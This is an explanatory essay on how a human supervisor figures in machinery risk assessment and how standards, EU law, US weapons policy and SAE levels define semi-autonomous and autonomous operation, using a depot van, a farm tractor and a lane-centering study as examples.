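# Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation: the human supervisor in risk assessment

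## How a risk assessment works and what a human supervisor adds to it

A risk assessment is a structured study of how a machine could injure people, how likely and how serious the injuries would be, and whether the machine needs changing before it is used. The method developed around machines with an operator, a person who directly controls the machine while it works. Many automated machines instead have a supervisor, who watches and can intervene but does not continuously control the machine. Others run with nobody watching. An assessment that holds for one of these cases can be badly wrong for another, because a person near the controls prevents accidents in ways that the written assessment may not include.

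The difference now matters in practice. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and uncrewed vessels survey the seabed. The safety standard for automated farm machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) includes the example of a field cultivator that completes all its work without an operator. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, add space exploration and nuclear decommissioning. They say many of the engineering problems also occur in conventional systems but are more pressing when a system makes decisions with little or no human oversight.

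### The ISO 12100 sequence

ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) sets out the general method for machinery, in which the designer takes five steps in a fixed order: set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The designer repeats the process until the remaining risk is low enough. Road vehicles have their own standards, but the basic vocabulary is much the same.

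A delivery van in a depot yard can illustrate the steps of a risk assessment. The van drives between a gate, a row of charging bays and a loading dock, never faster than 10 km/h, and people cross the yard on foot.

Setting the limits means writing down what the van is for, where and for how long it will work, and who will be near it. These people include visitors and children who know nothing of the van's dangers. The team also records reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can cause. An example is a driver in a hurry cutting across the footpath. Kjellén and Albrechtsen explain in a textbook chapter on machinery risk that this step familiarises the team with the machine and produces a description they can use in later steps. The assessment covers only what is within the limits, so if the team specifies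 a dry surface, the van has not been assessed on ice.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm in ISO 12100 means physical injury or damage to health, so damage to property, such as a dented door, does not count. The van's main hazard is its moving mass. A hazardous situation arises when somebody is exposed to it, for instance a loader walking behind the van as it reverses. A hazardous event is one that can then cause the injury, such as the van rolling on after the loader has stopped. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reproduces ISO's practical guide to the method, ranks hazard identification as the most important step, since a team can only reduce risks that it has found. The team can work backwards from a checklist of injuries (what in this yard could crush a foot?) or forwards from things that go wrong (what happens if the brakes fade?). Working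 backwards can miss hazards if the checklist is incomplete, while working forwards is more thorough but can take too long to be practical.

To estimate a risk, the team combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Severity is the extent of the injury, and teams usually assume the worst that could realistically happen, which for a person under a reversing van is death. In the guide, probability depends on exposure (how often and for how long people are in the van's path), the chance of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The team then looks up the risk level on a chart. In one sample chart from the Bureau of Indian Standards, a catastrophic injury is a high risk if "likely", a medium risk if "unlikely" and a low risk if "remote". These ratings are judgements, so two competent teams may rate the same yard differently. According to the guide,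 the benefit comes more from the discipline of considering every element than from the precision of the answer.

In the evaluation, the team decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, ISO sets an order of preference for reducing it. The first choice is to change the design, for example by laying out the yard so that vans never need to reverse, or by lowering their top speed. The second is to add safeguards, which are either physical barriers, such as a fence along the footpath, or protective devices, such as a sensor that triggers the brakes when it detects a person. The last is to provide warnings and instructions. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the depot has added its own, such as training, safe working procedures and supervision.

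ISO 12100 includes supervision as something for the user to organise, but ISO puts the user's measures outside the scope of the standard. The standard depends on a person more directly for an emergency stop, which ISO defines as a function that "a single human action" sets off. An emergency stop button on the side of the van is therefore useful only while somebody is close enough to press it.

A stop is meant to bring the van to a safe state, a condition of acceptable risk that the system can reach and hold. This usually means standing still with the brake on and the drive off. But a van that stops across the fire gate creates a different danger, and one that stops with a wheel on somebody's leg is not in a safe state.

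After adding a measure, the team repeats the assessment. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists what to check, including whether the limits have changed, whether the measure has introduced new hazards and whether it has made existing risks worse. Automatic braking may protect people on foot but create a new hazard by throwing a loader who is standing in the van's cargo area.

ISO is revising the standard. The draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the core vocabulary and adds a definition of tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and that at least meets legal requirements. It also has new provisions on remote control and a reference to AI whose behaviour evolves by itself. The British listing, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), dates a third draft to 20 July 2026, and the German one, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100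 Safety of machinery* (2026), gives 14 September as the end of the comment period. Until ISO publishes the new edition, designers work to the 2010 edition.

### Three arrangements for the same van

With a driver at the wheel, the van has an operator, and a person controls its movement from moment to moment.

Now suppose the van drives itself while a supervisor watches, either from the cab or from an office with live video of the yard and a stop control. Companies that test automated cars on public roads commonly use this arrangement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 paper on automated vehicles, describes the "safety driver", who monitors the car at all times and must take over if the technology fails or another emergency arises. Watching counts as direct oversight only if the supervisor can take over in time to prevent harm. A supervisor whose video arrives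 several seconds late may be unable to prevent any of the accidents they see.

In the remaining arrangement, the van drives itself and nobody watches in real time. A planner may have entered the route that morning, a technician may be on call, and a loader may be riding in the back, but none of them is ready to stop the van. ISO makes a similar distinction for farm machines. Starting or stopping a function, or telling the machine how to handle an exception, counts as operator interaction, but configuring or programming the machine beforehand does not. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) makes the equivalent point about passengers in a driverless taxi, who can choose the destination and answer questions without being drivers available to take control.

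People commonly say the human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only on a human command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person supervises it and can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts with no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the phrases this way for robotic weapons, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses them in much the same way for automated processes in general.

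The shorthand describes a person's position relative to the loop, which does not always match what the person can do. Human Rights Watch allowed for this by classing some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same caution applies in the yard, however the van's manufacturer has formally defined "semi-autonomous" or "fully autonomous".

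### The jobs that go with the person

A specification for the van will probably state that the driver steers and brakes, but it is much less likely to state that the driver spots a missing drain cover. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) raises this problem for cars with partial automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver does everything else. The usual definition assumes that these remaining tasks are complete, coherent and possible for a human to perform. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, find a similar gap in the safety standards for road vehicles, whose terminology includes assumptions from human-supervised driving. For a risk assessment, the supervisor's work consists of five jobs: noticing the unexpected, judging whether to continue, stopping or taking over, dealing with bystanders, and handling the aftermath.

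Noticing the unexpected means noticing anything the designers did not think to list. Koopman and Widen give the example of a perception system whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing. It might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. A human driver would need no special preparation to recognise the worker.

A supervisor judges whether to continue in order to keep the machine within the conditions it was assessed for. Traditional safety work often leaves this to the operator. For example, an aircraft's safety case may rely on the pilot to avoid extreme weather. If a van's assessment covers only a dry yard, the driver enforces that limit on a frosty morning by leaving it parked.

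Of the supervisor's jobs, assessments are most likely to mention stopping or taking over, because it has a visible control. But a stopped vehicle can still cause problems. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in situations their software could not handle and got in the way of emergency crews. The city's responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured a person, but they delayed and distracted crews. A driver could have talked to the firefighters and moved the car, which falls under the job of dealing with bystanders.

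The aftermath matters because an accident can get worse after the first impact. In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still struck them. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then lost track of the pedestrian and began pulling over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Koopman and Widen argue that no vehicle should move again until somebody or something has established where the injured person is.

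In the yard, all five of the driver's jobs can affect a single hazard. The van is reversing towards the dock, and a loader kneels behind it to pick up a dropped parcel. If the driver is attentive, a team might reasonably rate a fatal injury as "unlikely", which is a medium risk on the sample chart. The table shows the driver's jobs being removed one at a time.

| Job | What the driver does | What changes in the assessment if nobody has the job |
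|---|---|---|
| Noticing the unexpected | Sees the parcel fall and expects somebody to go after it | Hazard identification: a kneeling person becomes a separate case, and the team needs evidence that the sensors detect it |
| Judging whether to continue | Waits when rain blurs the rear camera | Limits: "clear camera view" is no longer a safe assumption, and the van needs a way to check it |
| Stopping or taking over | Brakes | Probability: automatic braking has to provide all the protection that the driver's foot used to provide |
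| Dealing with bystanders | Sounds the horn, or waves the loader clear | Exposure and avoidance: the loader may stay in the path longer, with no way of knowing whether the van will wait |
| Handling the aftermath | Keeps the van still and calls for help | Severity: a trapped person may stay trapped, or the van may move again, so the design needs a restart lock and an alarm that reaches somebody |

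If nothing takes over these jobs, "unlikely" is hard to defend. Changing that entry to "likely" raises the risk from medium to high, even though the van's weight and speed are the same. The team also cannot rely much on the loader to get out of the way. In one example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, avoidance counts as possible only if the moving parts travel slower than 0.25 metres per second and the worker knows the risk, can notice the danger and can react. A van reversing at walking pace moves at more than five times that speed, and the loader may not notice it while looking at a parcel.

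Some entries improve when the driver is removed. A crash cannot injure anyone in an empty cab, and ISO lists automated loading and unloading as a way to limit people's exposure to hazards. Software does not get tired during a shift. Koopman and Widen also acknowledge that human drivers make every type of mistake they describe in automated vehicles. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the driver's mistakes and the driverless van's safeguards. The team has to record which person, device or procedure now does each of the five jobs, and how reliably.

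## What "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" mean in standards and law

An assessor usually sees a machine's label before learning who will do the supervisor's five jobs, and the label is a poor guide to who that will be. Mining, farming, the military and the car industry have each either defined "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" for themselves or rejected the words. Their definitions use different criteria, so the same machine with the same software can be semi-autonomous in one document and autonomous in another.

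For example, a tractor might pull a cultivator up and down a long field. On each pass it steers itself, holds its speed, keeps the cultivator at the right depth and stops if its sensors detect something in the way. The farmer drives the turns on the headlands, the strips at each end of the field, because one has a ditch and the other a footpath. If a pass is 400 metres long and the tractor works at 8 km/h, it runs alone for three minutes, and then the farmer drives for perhaps thirty seconds. The tractor drives itself for about 86% of the working time. All of this would be true whether the farmer spent those three minutes watching the ground ahead from the cab, reading in the cab or talking to a neighbour at the gate.

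### How much of the working cycle the machine does alone

The first edition of ISO 17757, the mining and earth-moving standard, is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). It defines autonomous mode as a mode in which a machine performs all its safety-critical functions, and all the digging or hauling in its defined operations, without operator interaction. An autonomous machine is intended to work this way "during its normal operating cycle". A semi-autonomous machine does so for part of the cycle and "requires active control by an operator" for some of its tasks. ISO confirmed the second edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024, and exact wording for a contract should come from that edition.

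The definitions for mining machines fit the tractor well enough by analogy. Under them, the tractor is semi-autonomous because somebody has to drive the headlands.

The definition is strict because it covers "all" the safety-critical functions. If the tractor steered and held its depth but relied on the farmer to look out for walkers, it would not be in autonomous mode, even with nobody touching the wheel. ISO would treat it as a manually operated machine with a "function-specific automated feature", in the same group as traction control and antilock brakes. The operator gives such a feature some authority over one control but remains solely responsible for safety.

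The mining standard's requirements depend mostly on the mode a machine is in. ISO uses a single abbreviation for autonomous machines and for semi-autonomous machines in autonomous mode, and requires a way to stop both from a safe distance. The recommended lights are flashing blue for autonomous mode and green for manual. A worker walking towards a haul truck needs to know whether anyone is driving it at that moment, rather than how much of the shift it drives itself.

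The farming standard, ISO 18497-1, divides machines in a similar way but is more careful about what the words describe. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) combines two distinctions: a function such as steering is either automated or not, and it runs in either manual or autonomous mode. Four terms cover the combinations:

- manual non-automated, as when the operator adjusts the height of an implement by hand
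- partially automated, as when the machine holds the height that the operator sets
- semi-autonomous, when automated functions run in autonomous mode for part of the operating cycle and an operator controls the machine for the rest
- autonomous, when they run in autonomous mode for the whole cycle

ISO notes under each of the four terms that the term "is not a level or a category of a machine". ISO considered farm machinery too varied for such combinations to determine the protective measures, and decided against SAE's numbered levels for the same reason.

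Both standards depend on what counts as a cycle. In the farming standard, an operating cycle is the complete set of tasks in "a defined operation", so whoever defines the operation can influence the label. If the tractor's manufacturer defined the operation as a single pass, which the tractor completes alone, the mining wording would arguably make it an autonomous machine. Under the farming standard, the tractor stays semi-autonomous however the manufacturer divides up the work. One of ISO's examples of "semi-autonomous" is a cultivating machine that completes an entire cycle by itself but that an operator also uses manually for other cycles. In the matching example of an autonomous machine, the machine has to complete all its cycles without operator interaction.

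Requests for help raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a driverless tractor stops for an empty plastic sack and sends the farmer a picture, and the farmer taps "drive on". Exception handling counts as operator interaction in both ISO standards. On a strict reading, a tractor that needed one such answer a day would therefore not be autonomous under the farming definition.

### Interaction that is not permanent

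European law is less strict about occasional operator input, such as a tap on a phone. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery sold in the EU. Its Annex III defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all the essential safety functions work, within its travel and working area, "without permanent interaction of an operator".

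Under this wording, a machine counts as autonomous if it has an autonomous mode, regardless of how much of its cycle it spends in that mode. The annex's definitions for mobile machinery don't include a semi-autonomous class. The tractor would be autonomous mobile machinery, and the farmer would be its "driver" at the headlands. European Union law uses "driver" for any operator responsible for the machine's movement, whether on board, on foot beside it or using a remote control.

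The European definition also covers only the safety functions, whereas the mining definition includes the work as well. If the tractor detected people and stopped by itself, it could meet the European definition even if the farmer adjusted the cultivator's depth from a tablet all day. It would not meet the mining definition, because a person would be controlling part of the work throughout.

The definition doesn't specify how much interaction counts as "permanent". The term presumably covers constantly watching for walkers but not giving one answer a day. A farmer who has to look up every twenty seconds is somewhere in between.

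An assessor should establish whether the regulation and the farming standard apply before arguing over the meaning of "autonomous". The regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor regulation, No 167/2013, but not machinery mounted on them. The example tractor may therefore fall outside the definition, while a purpose-built cultivating robot that the tractor rules do not cover would fall within it. The farming standard does not apply on public roads, so it stops covering the tractor when the farmer sends it along a public road to the next field.

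### Who selects the target

The US military's definitions are about a decision. The definitions used here come from the 25 January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Anyone relying on the wording should check for a newer edition.

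The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks, for example, counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank is too general.

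Under this definition, a semi-autonomous weapon can track targets, decide when to fire and home in on them by itself. Fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous, although nobody steers them after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target. By the mining measure, such a missile would be autonomous because it completes the whole flight alone.

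Human supervision does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous either. The Department of Defense has a separate term for autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but it still classifies them as autonomous. An autonomous weapon can therefore be under closer human supervision during an attack than a semi-autonomous missile.

By the military test, the tractor is semi-autonomous because the farmer chose the field, which is the nearest thing it has to a target. It would still be semi-autonomous if it could also drive the headlands by itself. If a robotic weeder replaced the cultivator and was told to remove thistles, the weeder would be autonomous, even if the farmer walked beside it with a hand on the stop button. The farmer would have specified only a type of plant, much as an operator might specify a model of tank, and the weeder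 would select each thistle.

The two definitions also differ in a small way that matters for safety. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only selected targets. A weapon able to choose its own targets can therefore count as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only on targets an operator has chosen. The directive's flow chart lets weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use go ahead without the special review by senior officials. Since the label in such a case describes a rule of use, an assessor would want to know whether anything in the machine enforces that rule.

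Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often believe it does. For weapons that go to special review, officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser condition than requiring a human in the loop.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. CSIS wants the definition to cover the drone or missile and also the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

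CSIS's point applies to any machine, because the label depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. Suppose a farm-management program chooses which fields to cultivate and the farmer approves the day's list with one tap. If the system is only the tractor, its field was chosen from outside, but if it includes the program, the system chose the field and a person agreed. ISO's mining standard uses a wide boundary that includes the supporting systems and infrastructure that make autonomous mode possible, such as the communications network and the satellite-positioning base station.

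### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International, the engineering body whose numbered levels describe automated driving, discourages the word altogether. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. (The same text, with minor editorial differences, is also available as ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).)

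SAE International objects to the word "autonomous" partly because people use it inconsistently. Some mean only full automation, others mean any driving automation, and some US state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above, where the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. SAE also calls the word a "misnomer" because autonomy in law means self-governance, and even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

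In robotics, an autonomous system is a self-sufficient one that works without outside sources of information, according to *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, an interview about SAE's work on definitions. A haul truck that needs the mine's radio network is not autonomous by this definition, although it can be under the mining standard. In SAE's vocabulary, a car that depends on communication with outside systems would be "cooperative". SAE has objected to the word "autonomous" since the first version of J3016, according to its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022).

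The other terms on the list have similar faults. "Self-driving" can mean that no driver is present, that nobody is doing the driving, or only that a system is doing some part of it. "Unmanned" suggests an empty vehicle, but a person could be driving that vehicle remotely. If the farmer drove the headlands by video link, the tractor's cab would be empty all day, but the tractor would still need a driver at every turn. "Robotic" could describe almost any automation. SAE also warns against using "control" loosely, because the word means different things to engineers and lawyers. It prefers to state which parts of the driving each party performs.

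SAE International also recommends describing the driving, rather than the vehicle, as automated. A single car may have a parking feature that needs no help and a motorway feature that needs a driver watching the road, so how automated the driving is depends on which feature is engaged. The tractor likewise has one feature that follows a pass and none that turns at the headland.

SAE reserves "full driving automation" for a system that can drive on the road anywhere a typically skilled human reasonably could. A low-speed shuttle designed to work only in one city centre is therefore not "fully automated" in SAE's sense, even if it never needs a driver there. Under the farming standard, however, a cultivator that never leaves one farm can be called autonomous without qualification.

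### The people an autonomous machine still needs

None of these definitions requires a "fully autonomous" machine to operate without people. In the mining standard, an autonomous machine by definition has an operator, a person with "control and responsibility" for its operation, who may do little more than supervise. The operator can give the machine a destination without ending autonomous mode, and has to intervene before it moves again after a remote stop. European law provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery. The US military's definition applies to a weapon only "once activated", so somebody has already decided to switch it on. In a driverless delivery fleet, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, but SAE International notes that it does so for purposes set by the user, here the dispatcher.

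"Fully autonomous" usually has a narrower meaning, which is that nobody needs to control the machine during a defined task. People remain involved before and after the task, and when something unexpected happens. Even if the tractor could drive the headlands, the farmer would still map the field boundary, hitch up the cultivator, decide whether the soil was dry enough and deal with the sack. Mistakes in these jobs can cause accidents. A boundary drawn two metres too wide in the office could put the tractor in the ditch even if its steering worked perfectly. Human error is therefore still part of the risk assessment, although the person who makes the error may be far from the field when the accident happens.

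### What to write instead of the label

The definitions cover four separate questions: how much of the task the machine does, who chooses the goal, whether a person must be ready to act, and under what conditions the claimed autonomy holds. The answers can combine in any way, which is why the tractor gets different labels.

| Definition | What decides the label | The tractor | What would change the answer |
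|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | How much of the normal cycle runs in autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | The farmer has to watch for walkers: a manual machine with an automated feature |
| Farming | The same, counting all cycles of work | Semi-autonomous | The tractor drives the headlands too: autonomous |
| EU machinery law | Whether the safety functions work without permanent interaction | Autonomous, if the law applies | The farmer has to watch all the time: not autonomous |
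| US weapons policy | Who selects the target | Semi-autonomous, by analogy | The tractor chooses the field: autonomous |
| Road vehicles | Who does the driving, who takes over when the system cannot continue, and where | No such label; SAE would describe the feature | Somebody must be ready to take over during a pass: a different level |

The most important question for a risk assessment is usually whether a person must be ready to act, and most of the labels are a poor guide to this. SAE's levels specify it directly, but only as a role that the design gives a person. ISO/SAE International explain that a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Someone who is supposed to be ready to take over keeps that role even when asleep. This is reasonable for a vocabulary, but an assessor cannot treat the role as evidence that the person will act.

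A short description is more useful than any of the labels. For the tractor it might read:

> The operation is cultivating Long Field, from entering at the gate to leaving. On each pass the tractor steers, controls its speed and depth, and detects and stops for people. The farmer drives every turn from the cab and chooses the field, depth and route, which the tractor cannot change. During a pass the farmer is in the cab but may be doing something else, and nobody else is watching. No protective measure depends on the farmer reacting during a pass. This description applies in daylight, on dry ground, with the footpath closed and the boundary map checked that morning. The tractor halts 10 metres before each headland and stays there until the farmer takes the wheel.

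Each of these sentences is checkable, and some may be false. If tests show that the sensors miss a person lying in stubble, the assessor has to change the sentence about the farmer's reactions and needs a figure for reaction time. The tractor covers about 2.2 metres a second, so a farmer who takes five seconds to look up and press the brake cannot protect anyone less than about 11 metres ahead, and the braking distance adds to that.

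The assessor should also note what enforces each statement. Software might keep the tractor inside its boundary, while the footpath closure may depend on a sign that walkers ignore. The label is the same whether "the farmer drives every turn" is a line in the manual or a physical limit on the tractor.

The handover at the headland needs its own entry in the risk assessment, because it happens every three and a half minutes and the term "semi-autonomous" doesn't imply it. The assessor should record how the tractor detects that the farmer has taken the wheel, and what it does if the farmer is still at the gate.

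## How autonomy levels set the scope of a risk study

The short description of the tractor is a scope statement, which records what a risk study will examine and what it will assume. Several industries shorten the work of writing one by declaring a level, a number on a scale from full human control to little or none. A team that hears "Level 2" or "Grade 4" can fill in much of the scope straight away, but it may also fill in things that the level does not cover.

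### What the scope fixes

The scope of a risk study has six main entries: the system boundary, functions, modes, operating conditions, people involved and foreseeable misuse. A car with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane, can illustrate them.

The system boundary separates the parts under study from the parts that the team assumes will work. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) treated adjacent systems as black boxes that functioned properly. If a team drew the boundary around only the cameras and the control computer, its study would not cover a failed steering motor.

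The functions are what the system does inside that boundary, such as finding the lane markings, choosing a path and requesting a steering angle. The modes include off, engaged and handing control back to the driver. The operating conditions might be motorways with clear markings, in daylight, below 130 km/h. The people are the driver, the passengers and everyone else on the road. An obvious misuse is reading a phone while the feature is engaged.

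A declared autonomy level mostly fills in the scope entries about people, functions and misuse. The team can use it to identify who is supposed to be driving and who is supposed to be watching, and therefore which human failures to study. The team still has to state the boundary and the operating conditions separately.

### From one number to four

The best-known early scale came from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The middle levels are the most useful for a risk study. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so it does nothing if the supervisor has fallen asleep. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, even if the supervisor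 is asleep.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a single number left out too much about a system's automation. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A lane-departure warning, for example, automates the first two stages almost completely but leaves the decision and the steering to the driver, while lane centering automates all four. Most later industrial scales still used a single number, because it is much easier to put in a contract or a law.

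### The SAE levels

SAE's scale for road vehicles, the most widely used of these, assigns each part of the driving to a person or to the system. The fallback covers what happens when the automation can no longer do its task, and who or what responds.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
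| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The steps from Level 2 to Level 4 change the scope most.

At Level 2 the design relies on a driver who can take over without notice. The study therefore treats driver inattention as foreseeable misuse and covers whatever the manufacturer has installed to detect it. In an interview with SAE International (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, said that Tesla's check for a hand on the steering wheel had proved easy to defeat with a hanging counterweight. A Level 2 study should include drivers who deliberately defeat the monitoring as well as those distracted by a phone.

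At Level 3 a person may stop watching the road, so the study examines the handover instead of treating looking away as misuse. The team has to establish how early the system recognises that it is reaching its limits, how it alerts the person, and what it does if nobody responds. Wendling argued that a system cannot sensibly hand over in the middle of an emergency, so a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every urgent situation itself before asking for help. German law already required this. ISO/SAE International give the example of a vehicle that stops in its lane if the person never responds.

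The system boundary also changes between Levels 2 and 3. ISO/SAE International exclude automatic emergency braking from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. At Level 2 it is a separate system, so the study may omit it unless the scope names it. From Level 3 upwards, crash avoidance is part of the automated driving system's function, so failures to avoid a crash belong in the same study as steering and speed control failures.

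At Level 4 the team can no longer count on a person as the fallback, so the system must handle every fallback automatically. Some Level 3 vehicles can also pull over by themselves. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder. A Level 3 system may be unable to reach an acceptable stop there and can rely on the person, but a Level 4 system must reach one without help. A Level 4 study therefore has to establish how the vehicle would do this on every stretch of the route, and after failures as serious as a complete loss of power.

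A risk study of a Level 4 car may still need to cover the handover. If the car has a steering wheel and a person drives it after leaving the motorway, the team has to study that change of control. They can leave the handover out only if nobody can take over the driving.

### The lane-centering analysis

Brewer and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, tested how much the autonomy level affects the results. Working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, they analysed a generic lane-centering system at Levels 1 to 5, using 48 driving scenarios. They gave each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by the method in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The ASIL sets how rigorous the engineering must be, from A (lowest) to D (highest). It depends partly on controllability, the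 ability of the people involved to avoid harm once a hazardous event has begun.

Unusually, the analysts rated Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, because research on human attention had convinced them that a Level 2 driver would not always be ready to take over.

Brewer and colleagues identified five hazards:

- the system steers too little, and the car leaves its lane
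- the system steers too much, and the car leaves its lane
- the system cuts out unexpectedly
- control passes badly between driver and system
- the system interferes with other vehicle systems

Four of the five were rated B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an engaged driver. They were rated D at Level 2 with a disengaged driver and at Levels 3, 4 and 5. (At Levels 4 and 5, the rating for a bad transfer of control applies only if a human can resume driving.) The fifth, steering too much, was rated D throughout because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheels, so even an attentive driver might be unable to correct it.

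The whole increase from B to D therefore occurred between two Level 2 cases. The team cannot tell which rating to use if the scope specifies only "Level 2". The scope also needs to state whether the design keeps the driver engaged, and give evidence for it.

Above that point, the level did not affect the ratings, but it did affect which safe states were available. The system could switch off immediately if the driver was engaged, but only after adequate notice at Level 3 or with a disengaged driver at Level 2. At Levels 4 and 5 there might be no manual control to return to, so the safe states included pulling over or stopping.

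A higher autonomy level can also change the risk assessment of parts outside the study's original boundary. If the motor in an ordinary power-steering system fails, the system can turn off its assistance and warn the driver, who can still steer with more effort. If an automated system steers through the same motor and nobody is ready to steer, turning the motor off leaves the car without steering. Brewer and colleagues concluded that turning it off might then be acceptable only if a second system could steer until the driver took over, for example by braking the wheels on one side. A supplier that assessed the motor years earlier for cars with drivers may not know that it is now used when nobody is ready to steer.

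The analysts assigned the worst controllability value to Levels 4 and 5 because they found no clear guidance on controllability at those levels in ISO 26262 at the time. The D ratings at those levels therefore rest on a cautious assumption rather than a finding about how people in such cars behave.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Under SAE's 2021 revision, the level given to a vehicle that gets help from a person elsewhere depends on what that person does. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating in real time, whereas remote assistance means sending advice or permission to a vehicle that continues to drive itself.

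Wendling gives the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The vehicle contacts a person in the operations centre. It is Level 3 if that person steers it around the car using a joystick and the vehicle's cameras, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

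Even when the vehicle, the obstacle and the path around it are the same, the autonomy level changes what a risk study must cover. A Level 3 study, where a person steers remotely, must cover the joystick, the video delay and a connection failure while the vehicle is in the oncoming lane. A Level 4 study, where the person instructs the vehicle instead of steering it, must cover a wrong instruction and whether the vehicle would notice an oncoming lorry that the person had missed. A company that offers both kinds of help has both sets of hazards, so the team should list the kinds of help before it assigns a level.

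### Railways, ships and aircraft

Other industries count different things, and a declared number has different consequences in each.

| Scale | What increases with the number | What a declared number triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Railway grades of automation, 0 to 4 | The train-operating jobs that pass from staff to the system | A list of functions that the system must perform, and a specific safety standard for urban trains without drivers |
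| The IMO's degrees for ships, 1 to 4 | Control from elsewhere, then by software, with crew leaving the ship | A review of existing maritime rules, with no design requirements |
| EASA's AI levels for aviation, 1 to 3 | The AI's authority compared with the human's | The assurance objectives that apply, together with how critical the function is |
| SAE levels, 0 to 5 | The driving tasks that pass to the system | Nothing by itself, though laws and contracts may attach duties to a level |

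The railway grades come closest to setting a scope on their own. At grade 2, the system drives between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track. Grade 3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver, and grade 4 trains can run without any staff on board. Each grade specifies which jobs must be done and who must do them. Preventing a collision with a person on the track is the driver's job at grade 2 and becomes the system's at grade 3, so a team planning that change knows to include track intrusion in the study. IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban railways, covers driverless and unattended trains. The grades can be this specific because these trains run on a dedicated track, where the engineers know the route, the speeds and the places where people can get in.

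The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the human. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 AI acts largely by itself. The AI level and the criticality of the function determine what an applicant has to demonstrate. EASA's 2024 guidance set objectives for Levels 1 and 2 but not for Level 3.

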